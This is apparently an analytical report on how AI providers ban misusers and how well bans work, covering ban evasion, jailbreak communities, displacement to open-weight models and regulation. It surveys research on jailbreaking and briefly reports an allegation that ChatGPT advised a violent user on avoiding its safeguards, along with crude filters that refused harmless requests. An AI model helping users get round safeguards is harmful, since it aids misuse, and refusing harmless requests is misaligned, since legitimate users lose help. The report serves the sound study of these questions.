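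On 31 August 2026, the EU put ChatGPT under stricter supervision by designating it a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The category covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, including risks to fundamental rights.

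Designation as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives a banned user limited help, because the duties on complaints and outside review apply to platforms, not search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and say it is unclear whether the EU will ever designate the chat function itself. They think OpenAI arguably must include chat in its risk assessment anyway, as a system related to search.

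The designation could still improve the evidence. The official text from the Council of the EU requires very large search engines to publish moderation reports at least every six months, while OpenAI publishes its reports yearly. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study risks to society. If regulators accept that wrongful bans threaten fundamental rights, outsiders might be able to carry out the kind of random audit that providers have not published.

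Experience with social media suggests that outside reviewers often side with users but struggle to judge account bans. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, overturned the company's decision in more than three-quarters of the cases it decided in roughly its first year, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. Users choose which disputes to bring, so this figure doesn't measure how often companies make mistakes overall. In the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, companies can't or won't hand over the content the body needs to judge the decision independently, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

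An AI company would find it even harder to hand over such evidence, because it may consist of months of private conversations. The question has hardly come up yet. At the time of RTÉ's report, the centre handled disputes with six social media services and no AI provider, and its certificate from the Irish regulator is for social media.

### Verified access for people with risky jobs

Verified access is meant to prevent the mistakes that appeals correct only after the harm is done. Under OpenAI's programme for security professionals, users who verify their identity have more freedom to do work that the company's monitors might otherwise restrict. The same approach could suit a toxicologist who asks about poisons, or an analyst who has to read extremist propaganda. It gives reviewers some evidence about the person behind an ambiguous request, which they usually lack.

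Suppose 10,000 users send requests that look like hacking, and 500 of them are malicious. The monitor can't distinguish the two groups and restricts 80% of each, or 7,600 honest users and 400 malicious ones. The provider then offers verification, and 6,000 of the honest users and 25 of the malicious ones pass. If the provider stops restricting verified users, wrongful restrictions fall from 7,600 to 2,800, while 20 more malicious users get through.

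Whether that is a good trade depends on what those 20 do with their access. Most could probably do only modest damage with help finding software flaws, but even one could do unacceptable harm with help on biological weapons. Verification also confirms people's identities more reliably than their intentions. It may help against malicious users mainly through deterrence, because someone who has handed over a passport has more to fear from the police.

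No published figures appear to show whether verified access reduces wrongful restrictions. The few reports from users are discouraging, though they come from people with a reason to complain. In addition to the programmers who said they couldn't get through verification, a member of the security programme lost a $200-a-month account in the November wave, according to VPNLab. If OpenAI closed that account over something like a shared payment card, verification would not have helped, because it only addresses suspicion about a user's requests.

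The Russian complaints point to another limit. Honest users can lose access during an identity check, and people who have seen that happen may refuse one. Providers also use these checks to keep banned users from coming back, which gives users more reason to be wary of them.

Verification may also make life harder for honest people who can't or won't verify. In the example, 5% of the users sending suspicious requests were malicious initially. Once most of the honest ones have verified, 12% of the unverified users are malicious, so a provider has more reason to treat that group harshly. The honest users still in it would include students, hobbyists and independent researchers without an employer to vouch for them, and people who don't want to give an AI company their passport.

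## Second accounts and jailbreak communities

A ban can fail even when the provider has caught the right person, because that person may come back under another name. Criminologists call it incapacitation when a penalty prevents offences by removing the opportunity to commit them, as prison does for a burglar. Incapacitation doesn't depend on fear of punishment or respect for the rules, so it can work on people who aren't deterred by threats, such as a user with a throwaway account. But a ban, unlike prison, doesn't confine the person, so it prevents misuse only while they stay off the service.

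Keeping the worst offenders out may be the most a provider can achieve. In their study of Reddit, Zhou and colleagues concluded that after the most serious violations, moderation can make people post less but can't get them to follow the rules. They advise platforms to act against these users' accounts and not to expect better-worded messages to reform them.

### How long a ban keeps someone out

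Suppose a scammer uses a chatbot to write ten fraudulent messages a day. Whenever the provider bans the account, the scammer opens another after *a* days, and the provider takes *d* days to find and ban the new one. If this cycle repeats, the bans prevent this share of the messages:

a ÷ (a + d)

A scammer who returns after 2 days and stays hidden for 30 writes 300 messages every 32 days instead of 320, so the bans prevent about 6% of them. The share rises if the provider finds new accounts sooner or makes them slower to open:

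| Days before the scammer returns (a) | Days before the provider finds the new account (d) | Messages prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 6% |
| 2 | 5 | 29% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 30 | 5 | 86% |

The formula doesn't include the severity of the penalty. A permanent ban and a month's suspension both keep this scammer out for two days. For someone with years of saved work, a week's suspension might prevent more misuse than a ban, because that user has a reason to wait for the old account. If the scammer keeps a spare account ready, *a* is zero, and the bans only cause the scammer the trouble of replacing accounts.

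Most banned people may never return, which can make bans look more effective than they are. Suppose 80 of 100 banned users stay away for good, while the other 20 behave like the scammer in the first row. If those 20 were responsible for 90% of the misuse, the bans remove 80% of the offenders but prevent only about 15% of the misuse. That total is the 10% that came from the users who stayed away, plus 6% of the 90% that came from those who returned.

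### Recognising people who return

The best evidence on detecting banned users who return comes from Wikipedia. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) covers 8,551 pairs of accounts, each a banned account and a later one that the same person opened. The new accounts resembled the old ones in their usernames, the pages they edited and their writing style.

The researchers trained statistical models on such traits. Given one banned user who later returned and one who didn't, a model would rank the one who returned as more likely to evade the ban about 78% of the time. The equivalent figure for spotting a banned user's new account early on was 85%. When a model ranked old accounts by how well they matched a new one, it nearly always put the correct account first.

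These results probably overstate what a provider could do. The pairs include only people Wikipedia's editors had identified, so anyone who changed their habits enough to escape notice is missing. A score of 85% is also too low for automatic bans, because returners are rare, so most flagged accounts could belong to innocent people. Wikipedia edits are also public. An AI provider could find similar patterns in its users' conversations, but it would have to compare new customers' private chats with those of people it had banned.

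### The Tumbler Ridge case

According to the authorities, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home in February 2026, and then five pupils and a teacher at a school. Around two dozen people were injured, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

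O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the attacker's account. Staff reviewed it to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not report it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a report.

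OpenAI already had a system for detecting people who open new accounts after a ban for violence, but it missed the attacker's second account. The company found that account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave the police the details. O'Leary doesn't say when the attacker opened it, so we can't tell how long the ban worked.

OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, prioritizing the most dangerous, and to reassess periodically how readily its systems flag possible violence. It also promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact and said it would refer users in distress to local support.

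The company had already relaxed its criteria for telling the police. It now accepts that there may be a risk of imminent violence even if a user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary says OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. Work on the new criteria began "several months" before the letter, so probably before the attack. A provider that relaxes its criteria can also apply them to people it has already banned, but the letter doesn't mention OpenAI doing this.

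The reason OpenAI didn't contact the police in 2025 is in dispute. According to Bond, lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that the company's investigators recommended reporting to the police and that its global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) relays an allegation by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT advised the attacker on avoiding its safeguards. The magazine did not disclose its sources.

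The case shows that a ban can fail to keep a dangerous person off a service, but not that the ban caused harm. Without the ban, the attacker could have kept using her first account, and there is no public evidence that losing it made her more violent. This is also a single case, which we know about because it ended so terribly, and we wouldn't hear about a ban that stopped someone.

The ban may have made it harder for OpenAI to monitor someone it had already flagged for violence, because the second account started with no history. Leaving the first account open to watch it would have been risky too. The case more strongly suggests that a provider shouldn't rely on a ban alone when it fears violence offline, because the police can act there and the provider can't. But because planned attacks are so rare, reporting more users also means reporting more innocent ones.

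### Operations that came back

Organised groups also return. OpenAI labelled one of the ten cases in its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, "recidivist", and one of the seven in its October 2025 update. These counts don't give a return rate, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and can't label a returning group it fails to recognise.

The October case was "Stop News", a Russian influence operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier. Its operators were again using ChatGPT to write for websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. They had also started producing scripts for short videos, but they generated far fewer images than before. VIGINUM, a French government agency, reported that the operation's use of AI images fell drastically when OpenAI and Meta published their reports. Exposure may have changed how the group worked without stopping it.

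The group gained little by returning. In August 2025 its main African news account on X had 172 followers, and its most popular post had four retweets. Its YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, but OpenAI found no sign that people were sharing them. The bans may not explain this, since the operation had probably never reached many people. OpenAI had initially rated its reach higher because of apparent partnerships with British websites, which later research found were likely fictional.

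A banned group can also carry on without returning to the AI service. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of a Chinese operation it calls "Nine—emdash Line", which wrote posts attacking the president of the Philippines and activists in Hong Kong. The news site Philstar later found that part of the network was still posting on X, where OpenAI cannot remove accounts.

Refusals have the same limitation. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

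The campaign still achieved very little. Most of the posts that OpenAI traced got no visible response, and the user reported that social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals probably limited the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

OpenAI also learned about a wider effort from this user's account. The progress reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and they pointed to a website that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence operation in May 2024. If OpenAI had banned the user at the first refused request, the campaign would have lost an editor, but OpenAI would have missed this information. A delay can be more useful to an investigator than a quick ban, though OpenAI doesn't say that it left the account open on purpose.

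OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more Chinese groups that were using ChatGPT even though OpenAI blocks access from China. An X account in one group had posted images that "Nine—emdash Line" had also used, but OpenAI did not think this was enough to prove a connection. The other group wrote internal reports on how to keep its social media accounts running, and planned ahead for losing some of them to bans.

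Not every later case involves a return. OpenAI said that, to the best of its knowledge, a Russian campaign it exposed in August 2026 was new.

None of these groups seems to have offended more because of a ban. They had employers or clients and went back to work. Scammers in Cambodia also carried on after WhatsApp shut down their fake investment groups, writing messages that told their targets a competitor had falsely reported the groups. This is evidence that professionals do not respond to bans with defiance, though OpenAI's reports cover only what such users typed and may not show how they felt.

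How much a ban prevents also depends on how much the AI was helping. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models gave hackers abilities they couldn't have got elsewhere. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, banning the hackers only took away a convenience. Cutting off access should prevent more misuse as models become more capable.

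### What identity checks add and cost

Identity checks mainly work by increasing *a*, the time a banned person needs to return. If a check increased the scammer's return time from 2 days to 30, the bans would prevent 50% of the messages instead of 6%, even if the provider got no better at finding new accounts. Checks also strengthen deterrence, because they make a banned account harder to replace.

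Providers have begun to use several measures against second accounts. Anthropic asks some users for an identity document. According to 机器之心, around 2 November 2026 OpenAI started limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card. This may slow down resellers who run many subscriptions, but it doesn't stop a banned user from opening a free account. There appear to be no published figures on how long any of these measures keeps people out.

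Such identity checks should work best against someone acting alone, who has only one passport. An organisation with hundreds of staff can use hundreds of real identities, and it may not need its own staff. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation that hired researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. People recruited this way could pass an identity check honestly.

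Measures against second accounts mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. A family or small office that shares a payment card may accidentally reach the limit on accounts per card. Requiring identity documents from every new user would stop more second accounts, but hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products, and the company would have to protect a large store of sensitive records or trust a contractor to do so.

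Identity checks also make wrongful bans worse. An innocent person who loses an account can now often open another, which breaks the rules but harms nobody and spares them a slow appeal. If the provider ties the ban to a passport, a failed appeal means permanent exclusion. In the earlier example with human review, the provider still banned 49,750 innocent users. If half of them would otherwise have opened new accounts, a strict check would permanently exclude almost 25,000 people unless they won an appeal. A provider that introduces such checks therefore needs a better appeals process than one that doesn't.

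### Who joins jailbreak communities

Some users evade controls before they are banned. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model do what its safeguards forbid. People began sharing jailbreaks online as soon as ChatGPT came out in late 2022. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who were doing this openly in December 2022 and January 2023.

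The participants' jobs included professor, software engineer, artist, game designer and inventory manager at a cannabis farm. Some had doctorates, and others had left education after high school. All but four were men, partly because only four of the twelve women and other non-male people the researchers approached agreed to take part.

The participants described their community as close to a circle of friends. One thought at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active, and compared the way they built on each other's ideas to improvised comedy. Members took care not to claim credit for what others had found. They gathered on Twitter, on Reddit and in chat groups, so the community didn't depend on any one site.

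Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Many were also worried about AI and wanted to expose weaknesses in the safeguards before companies built risky products on them. One hoped to convince OpenAI's chief executive that he didn't have the technology under control. Others enjoyed the attention or wanted a job in the field. A few already tested models for their employers.

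Inie and colleagues do not report anger about a penalty as a motive for jailbreaking. But they looked for people who shared their work publicly, and they defined the activity they were studying as non-malicious. They also accept that interviewees were unlikely to confess to a crime. Their study describes the sociable, public part of jailbreaking and provides little evidence about people who keep quiet because they intend harm.

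Criminals have communities of their own. In 2025, OpenAI found several ChatGPT users developing software to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. It connected their accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups after seeing them post evidence of the work in a dedicated Telegram channel. Some people who test a model's limits are clearly motivated by profit, but interviews with volunteers and surveys of the public can't show how many.

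### Ordinary users who try again

Far more people try to get round a refusal than join a jailbreak community. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults, a sample that closely matched the population, and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. In mid-2024, more than a quarter of these regular users said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused to produce.

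That is about two-thirds of those who could remember a refusal. Among all the regular users, 32% of men and 16% of women had tried. Just over half of those who had tried gave entertainment as a reason, and similar shares gave exploring the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information. Many gave more than one reason.

Grosse and Ebert call all of this jailbreaking, but their definition is broad enough to include someone who politely rewords a question that the chatbot misunderstood. The figures are also self-reported and more than two years old, and newer models refuse fewer harmless requests.

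The survey didn't list over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, as a possible answer, so it can't show how many people were simply annoyed by it. Only two people wrote in a reason, and both described something like it. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot had misread the request and "I was doing nothing wrong". Some of those who said they wanted information may have felt the same way. Reddit users in the study by Gao and colleagues discussed ways around mistaken refusals, which suggests that this annoyance is common enough to matter.

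### How communities react to fixes and bans

*Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of how different families of jailbreaks spread online, offers some evidence on how communities respond when a company fixes a weakness. One basic family stopped circulating after October 2023, possibly because companies kept fixing the weaknesses it relied on. More elaborate ones followed, though the newest weren't necessarily the most effective. Fixes seem to have changed the form of jailbreaking without ending it or clearly making it more dangerous.

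A fix also avoids accusing anyone. Zhou and colleagues found that Reddit users followed the rules more often after a bot removed their post than after a human moderator did. They suggest that people take an automatic decision less personally. But bots may also handle simpler violations that are easier to correct, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation.

No published study appears to have followed a jailbreak community through a wave of bans or the closure of a forum. The nearest evidence is mildly encouraging. Attacks fell for 13 weeks after HackForums closed its market for denial-of-service attacks, and most Reddit users who lost their community became no more toxic elsewhere on the site. But people who swap jailbreak prompts for fun don't need a marketplace, as attackers who rely on a paid service do. They can swap prompts anywhere, and the ones Inie and colleagues interviewed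 were already using several sites.

Bans also work poorly against published jailbreaks, because everyone who has read one can still try it after its author is banned. Fixing the weakness it exploits stops all of these readers. A provider that bans people for sharing jailbreaks openly may also lose useful warnings. In the early months, AI developers learned from public collections of jailbreaks. If sharing moved to private groups, developers would find out about new jailbreaks later, while a determined offender might still get into those groups.

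Publishing jailbreaks can still do harm. Someone who gets an absurd answer from a chatbot for fun hasn't misused it, but the same method could help a reader who wants to do real damage. One interviewee had received this criticism from someone who wished the interviewee had never written about jailbreaks. Providers could reduce the conflict by giving curious people a permitted way to report weaknesses, with credit or payment. This would suit people who want recognition or a job, but it would do less for those who only want to play and wouldn't stop criminals.

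### How many would be there anyway

Bans can't explain most jailbreaking. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed had started within weeks of ChatGPT's release, for reasons that had nothing to do with punishment. A quarter of regular British users had tried to get round a refusal, and almost certainly far fewer had ever lost an account. Some members of jailbreak communities may be defiant, but nobody has counted how many.

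Several interviewees described games in which the aim was to get a model to say something forbidden, such as a drug recipe they had no intention of using. These games depend on models refusing some requests, so stricter safeguards could lead to more attempts of this kind.

More jailbreak attempts don't necessarily mean more misuse. Imagine that 100 people ask for something harmful and intend to use it. Without safeguards, all 100 get it. If the model refuses and two-thirds of them try again, as in the British survey, and half of those succeed, about 33 get it. The provider now records 67 jailbreak attempts instead of none, but misuse has fallen by two-thirds. For the refusals to increase misuse, they would have to attract enough new people to produce another 67 harmful successes. That is unlikely if the new people are only playing, unless many others use what they publish.

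Researchers could study the wave of account closures in November 2026 by checking whether more people than usual joined jailbreak forums in the following weeks, and whether the newcomers said they had lost an account. They would need to separate those who came to complain or to get their work back from those who went on to seek harmful material. OpenAI could also compare what returning users asked for before and after their bans, which would show whether the bans increased their misuse or merely failed to keep them out.

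## Users who move to other services and models

A ban that keeps someone off ChatGPT permanently does little for the public if that person does the same harm with another model, so displacement could cancel much of what a strict provider achieves. But studies of street criminals and online trolls, who can also go elsewhere, have mostly found that only part of their activity moves.

### How much crime moves when police arrive

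Moving takes effort because an offender has to find a new place, learn its risks and often accept worse conditions. People who offend because an opportunity is in front of them may not go looking for another.

Researchers have most often tested whether enforcement moves offending elsewhere by studying police patrols. *Hot Spots Policing and Crime Reduction* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of policing concentrated on small high-crime areas. Where the studies also measured crime nearby, it was more likely to fall than to rise. One possible reason is that offenders don't know exactly where the extra patrols end.

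A very large experiment in Bogotá was less encouraging. The city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to doubled patrols, better municipal services, both or neither (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*). Property crime appeared to move to nearby streets, while there were signs that homicide and rape fell. This makes sense if thieves want money and can get it one street away, whereas much violence starts with a quarrel between particular people. AI-assisted fraud is more like theft in this respect.

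Partial displacement still leaves a gain unless the misuse gets worse as it moves. Let m be the share of the prevented misuse that reappears elsewhere, and k the harm each instance does there, compared with the harm it would have done on the original service. Enforcement reduces total harm as long as

m × k < 1

If 40% of the misuse moves to other services, each instance there has to do 2.5 times as much harm as before to cancel the gain from enforcement. Studies of online platforms offer some evidence on both how much misuse moves and how its harm changes.

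### Communities that left Reddit

In 2015 Reddit closed several communities for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues used more than 100 million posts and comments to see whether the hatred spread to the rest of the site. They listed hateful words typical of the two communities and compared members' use of those words before and after the closures.

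More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of the hateful words by at least 80%, and the communities they moved to did not become more hateful, so m was small within Reddit. Some of the words were probably in-group slang that made less sense elsewhere, so hostility may have fallen less than the use of these words did. The study also can't show whether the people who quit Reddit became less hateful.

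*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, studied two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites: r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. After Reddit sanctioned the forums, members set up the websites and urged everyone to move there. The researchers looked for sudden changes in daily activity and content at the time of each move. They also matched accounts on the old and new sites to see how individual people changed.

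Both communities shrank, with fewer posts, active users and newcomers on their own sites than on Reddit. But the former members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation after the move. The researchers tracked individuals, so the increase was not simply due to more moderate members staying behind.

The result for r/The_Donald is the clearest evidence from these studies that k can exceed 1. Whether the move did more harm than good depends on how toxicity translates into harm, which the study did not measure. A smaller and angrier group recruits fewer people but might be more likely to produce someone violent.

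### Twitter after the attack on the Capitol

After a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had been spreading misinformation. *Post-January 6th Deplatforming Reduced the Reach of Misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect with a panel of more than 500,000 active users.

People who had followed the removed accounts shared less misinformation afterward, and many other users who spread it left Twitter without being banned. McCabe and colleagues could not determine how much of the change the removals caused, because the attack and the political events around it happened in the same days. Some of those who left presumably kept spreading misinformation elsewhere, to smaller audiences.

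The effect on followers was a large part of the benefit, and it has no close equivalent in AI. Someone who loses a ChatGPT account has no followers there who will now see harmful material less often.

### Customers of the denial-of-service market

The market for denial-of-service attacks is a better comparison, because its customers buy a private service and want a result, as many AI misusers do. Earlier police actions reduced attacks for 3 to 10 weeks. Since December 2022, police in several countries have run a larger campaign, seizing websites in two waves and setting up decoy sites that posed as sellers.

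*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) measured the results using web traffic, visits to the seized sites, millions of attack records, and conversations on forums and Telegram. When sellers reopened under new addresses, their sites looked much like the old ones but drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors. The first wave of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but the second had little effect. Overall, the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks.

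These findings seem to conflict, since a seller that loses most of its visitors should carry out far fewer attacks. The most likely explanation is that customers went to sellers the police had missed. Another possibility is that the few customers who found the reopened sites were the heaviest users. Either way, the takedown hurt particular sellers much more than the trade as a whole.

An AI provider that bans misusers is in a weaker position than these police forces, which tried to close many sellers at once, because the people it bans can still use its competitors. If the comparison holds, a ban by one company should disrupt its committed misusers for weeks at most. Casual misusers may never resume, just as many visitors to the seized sites didn't find the new addresses.

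### Whether an AI user needs an audience

Bans are probably less effective for AI than the studies of Reddit and Twitter suggest. A troll who moves to an obscure website loses the people he wanted to provoke, but a fraudster who switches chatbots can still reach his victims, who are on WhatsApp or Telegram and never knew which model wrote the messages.

Even propagandists, who depend on an audience, can switch AI models without losing it, because their followers are on social media. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a user linked to the Russian network Rybar who asked ChatGPT for a batch of tweets in a single prompt. Six X accounts posted one each. The most popular tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827. The difference in views came from the followers, all of whom Rybar would have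 kept if it had written the tweets with another model.

However, an audience is only one reason people stay with a service. Ordinary users have saved conversations, a paid subscription and a tool they know how to use. Someone who asks on impulse for a fake nude of a classmate and is refused has to find a less careful service, perhaps pay for it, and still want the picture by then. Some will, but the policing studies suggest that many won't. People who jailbreak for fun may not want to move either, since a model that refuses nothing offers no challenge.

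People who misuse AI on impulse should be the least likely to move to another service, and people who do it for a living the most likely. The people who do it for a living are also responsible for most of the serious cases that providers report. Moving can make them harder to stop. OpenAI learned about the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi because someone asked ChatGPT for help with it. If that person had run a model on a police computer instead, no AI company would have seen the request.

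### Groups that use several models at once

Some organised groups don't need to move, because they already use more than one model. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding banned users who combined several models. The operators of "Stop News", a Russian campaign that came back after an earlier ban, split a video script into short pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently for another company's video generator. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers used ChatGPT to help write phishing emails and asked it what else they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model.

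The user behind the Takaichi campaign claimed that police teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight model families, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it found cartoons from the campaign on the Japanese art site Pixiv. Most were labelled as AI-generated, and they don't appear to have come from OpenAI's models. So the campaign evidently still had access to AI despite ChatGPT's refusal.

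None of this shows that bans cause people to switch. "Stop News" wanted videos rather than text, and the hackers were looking into DeepSeek while ChatGPT was still answering them. Groups like these choose tools the way a business does, and would probably use several even without bans. But their habits do show that a ban delays them only briefly, because they already know how to use the alternatives.

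The closest thing to a documented move involves an influence operation that OpenAI exposed in 2024 under the name "A2Z". In 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation that had been using Claude, and OpenAI linked it to the same people. Neither company could see what they were doing on the other's service, so it is unclear whether they went to Claude because they lost access to ChatGPT or had used both from the start.

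All these cases also come from users whom OpenAI caught. Its later reports would not include anyone who left for good after a first ban, whether they gave up or switched to another service or model.

### How good the open-weight alternative is

Nobody can ban a user from a privately run open-weight model, so how much a ban achieves depends partly on how good these models are.

Open-weight models were very good by December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests and reports when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

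The gap varies from release to release, but it has been short for years:

| Open-weight model | Days behind the best closed model when released |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the secret tests probably better measure how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks.

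A gap of three months, or even ten, matters only for work that an older model can't do. According to OpenAI's October 2025 report, scammers mostly asked ChatGPT for simple things such as translation. Open-weight models have been able to translate scam messages for years, so banning these scammers deprives them of very little.

For hacking, a few months can matter more, because software companies can use the time to find and fix the flaws that the newest models can exploit. But older models are dangerous too. In an October 2026 report listed on its page *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could create working one-click attacks on the Firefox browser by studying fixes that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

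The best open-weight models are also hard to run privately. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the previous Kimi model had 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and that the new one is built on the same base. Even at half a byte each, that many parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, many times what a home computer has. A government agency or a criminal firm can buy or rent the machines. Someone acting alone would have to use a smaller, weaker model or pay a company to run the large one, and that company can close accounts too.

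### What safeguards open-weight models come with

Whatever protection an open-weight model has on a user's own machine must be built in before its developer releases it.

The British and American government institutes that test AI found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking but helped with it whenever they asked. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards blocked neither the writing of attack code nor hacking operations.

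For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit what the model knows. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's own test of attacking real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
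|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

This kind of safeguard suits open-weight models better than refusals do, because a model can't use a skill it never learned, even when nobody is monitoring it. But the cuts removed only about a tenth of K3.1 Pro's successes. The deliberately weakened model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, so a hacker who switched from K3 would have gained a more capable model.

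Users could also get around Moonshot's restraint by switching models. DeepSeek's model is just as free to download and did slightly better on the same test, so a hacker who finds Kimi lacking can use it instead. If a released model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

For an American provider, k therefore depends on what the misuser wants. A scammer who swaps ChatGPT for an open-weight model writes much the same messages, so k is about 1. A hacker who switches gets a somewhat less capable tool, which lowers k, but the new tool may refuse nothing, which raises k. The lack of refusals will often have the larger effect, since OpenAI found that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests from the hackers it banned in 2025.

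### Filters that drove users away

Most people who leave an AI service over its restrictions have never misused it. An early case was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to write stories with its players. In April 2021 its developer, Latitude, added a filter to stop sexual stories about children. The filter also caught harmless text, including a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. Players protested, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

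A group from the game's community then built a competitor, NovelAI, which promised not to read or censor its users' stories. It used adapted open-weight models that were much smaller than GPT-3, so its early customers accepted worse writing in return for more freedom and privacy. They objected both to Latitude's filter and to its statement that staff might read private stories that the filter flagged.

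Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, had a similar dispute in 2022 and 2023 over its filter for sexual content. Users organised petitions and recommended less restricted rivals to each other. The service still grew quickly, and its mobile app passed 1.7 million installs in its first week in May 2023. Total user numbers are therefore a poor measure of departures, because new users can outnumber those who leave.

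The filters in both episodes were crude by current standards. Both services also attracted people who wanted fiction, romance or sex, so filtering content made the main product worse for them. An accountant who uses Claude for spreadsheets may never get a refusal. Petitions and forum posts show how angry people were, but not how many of them left or what they did next. The AI Dungeon case establishes that strict filtering can create demand for a less restricted service, and that open-weight models make such a service quick to build.

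### Who leaves

The effect on misuse depends heavily on which users leave. Suppose a service has a million users, 1% of whom misuse it. The provider tightens its filter, and 40% of the misusers leave, along with 5% of everyone else. Although misusers are eight times as likely to leave, the service loses 49,500 harmless users and only 4,000 misusers, so more than nine in ten of the people who leave are harmless users.

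The provider would record a 40% fall in misuse on its service even if all 4,000 of those people continued misusing AI elsewhere. The harmless users who left don't affect the total amount of misuse, but they now pay a competitor, which may have weaker safeguards. If enough of them leave, strictness becomes a commercial disadvantage, and other companies have a reason to avoid it.

Harmless users may move more readily than this example assumes. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, direct refusals made participants much less willing to use the chatbot again. People doing legitimate work on dangerous subjects have the strongest reason to leave. If OpenAI's monitor keeps interrupting a security researcher, they can get the same help from Kimi K3 without the interruptions. If many of these people switch, real attackers will make up a larger share of those still sending OpenAI suspicious requests,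 and the open-weight models will gain skilled users who help improve them.

### Following users between services

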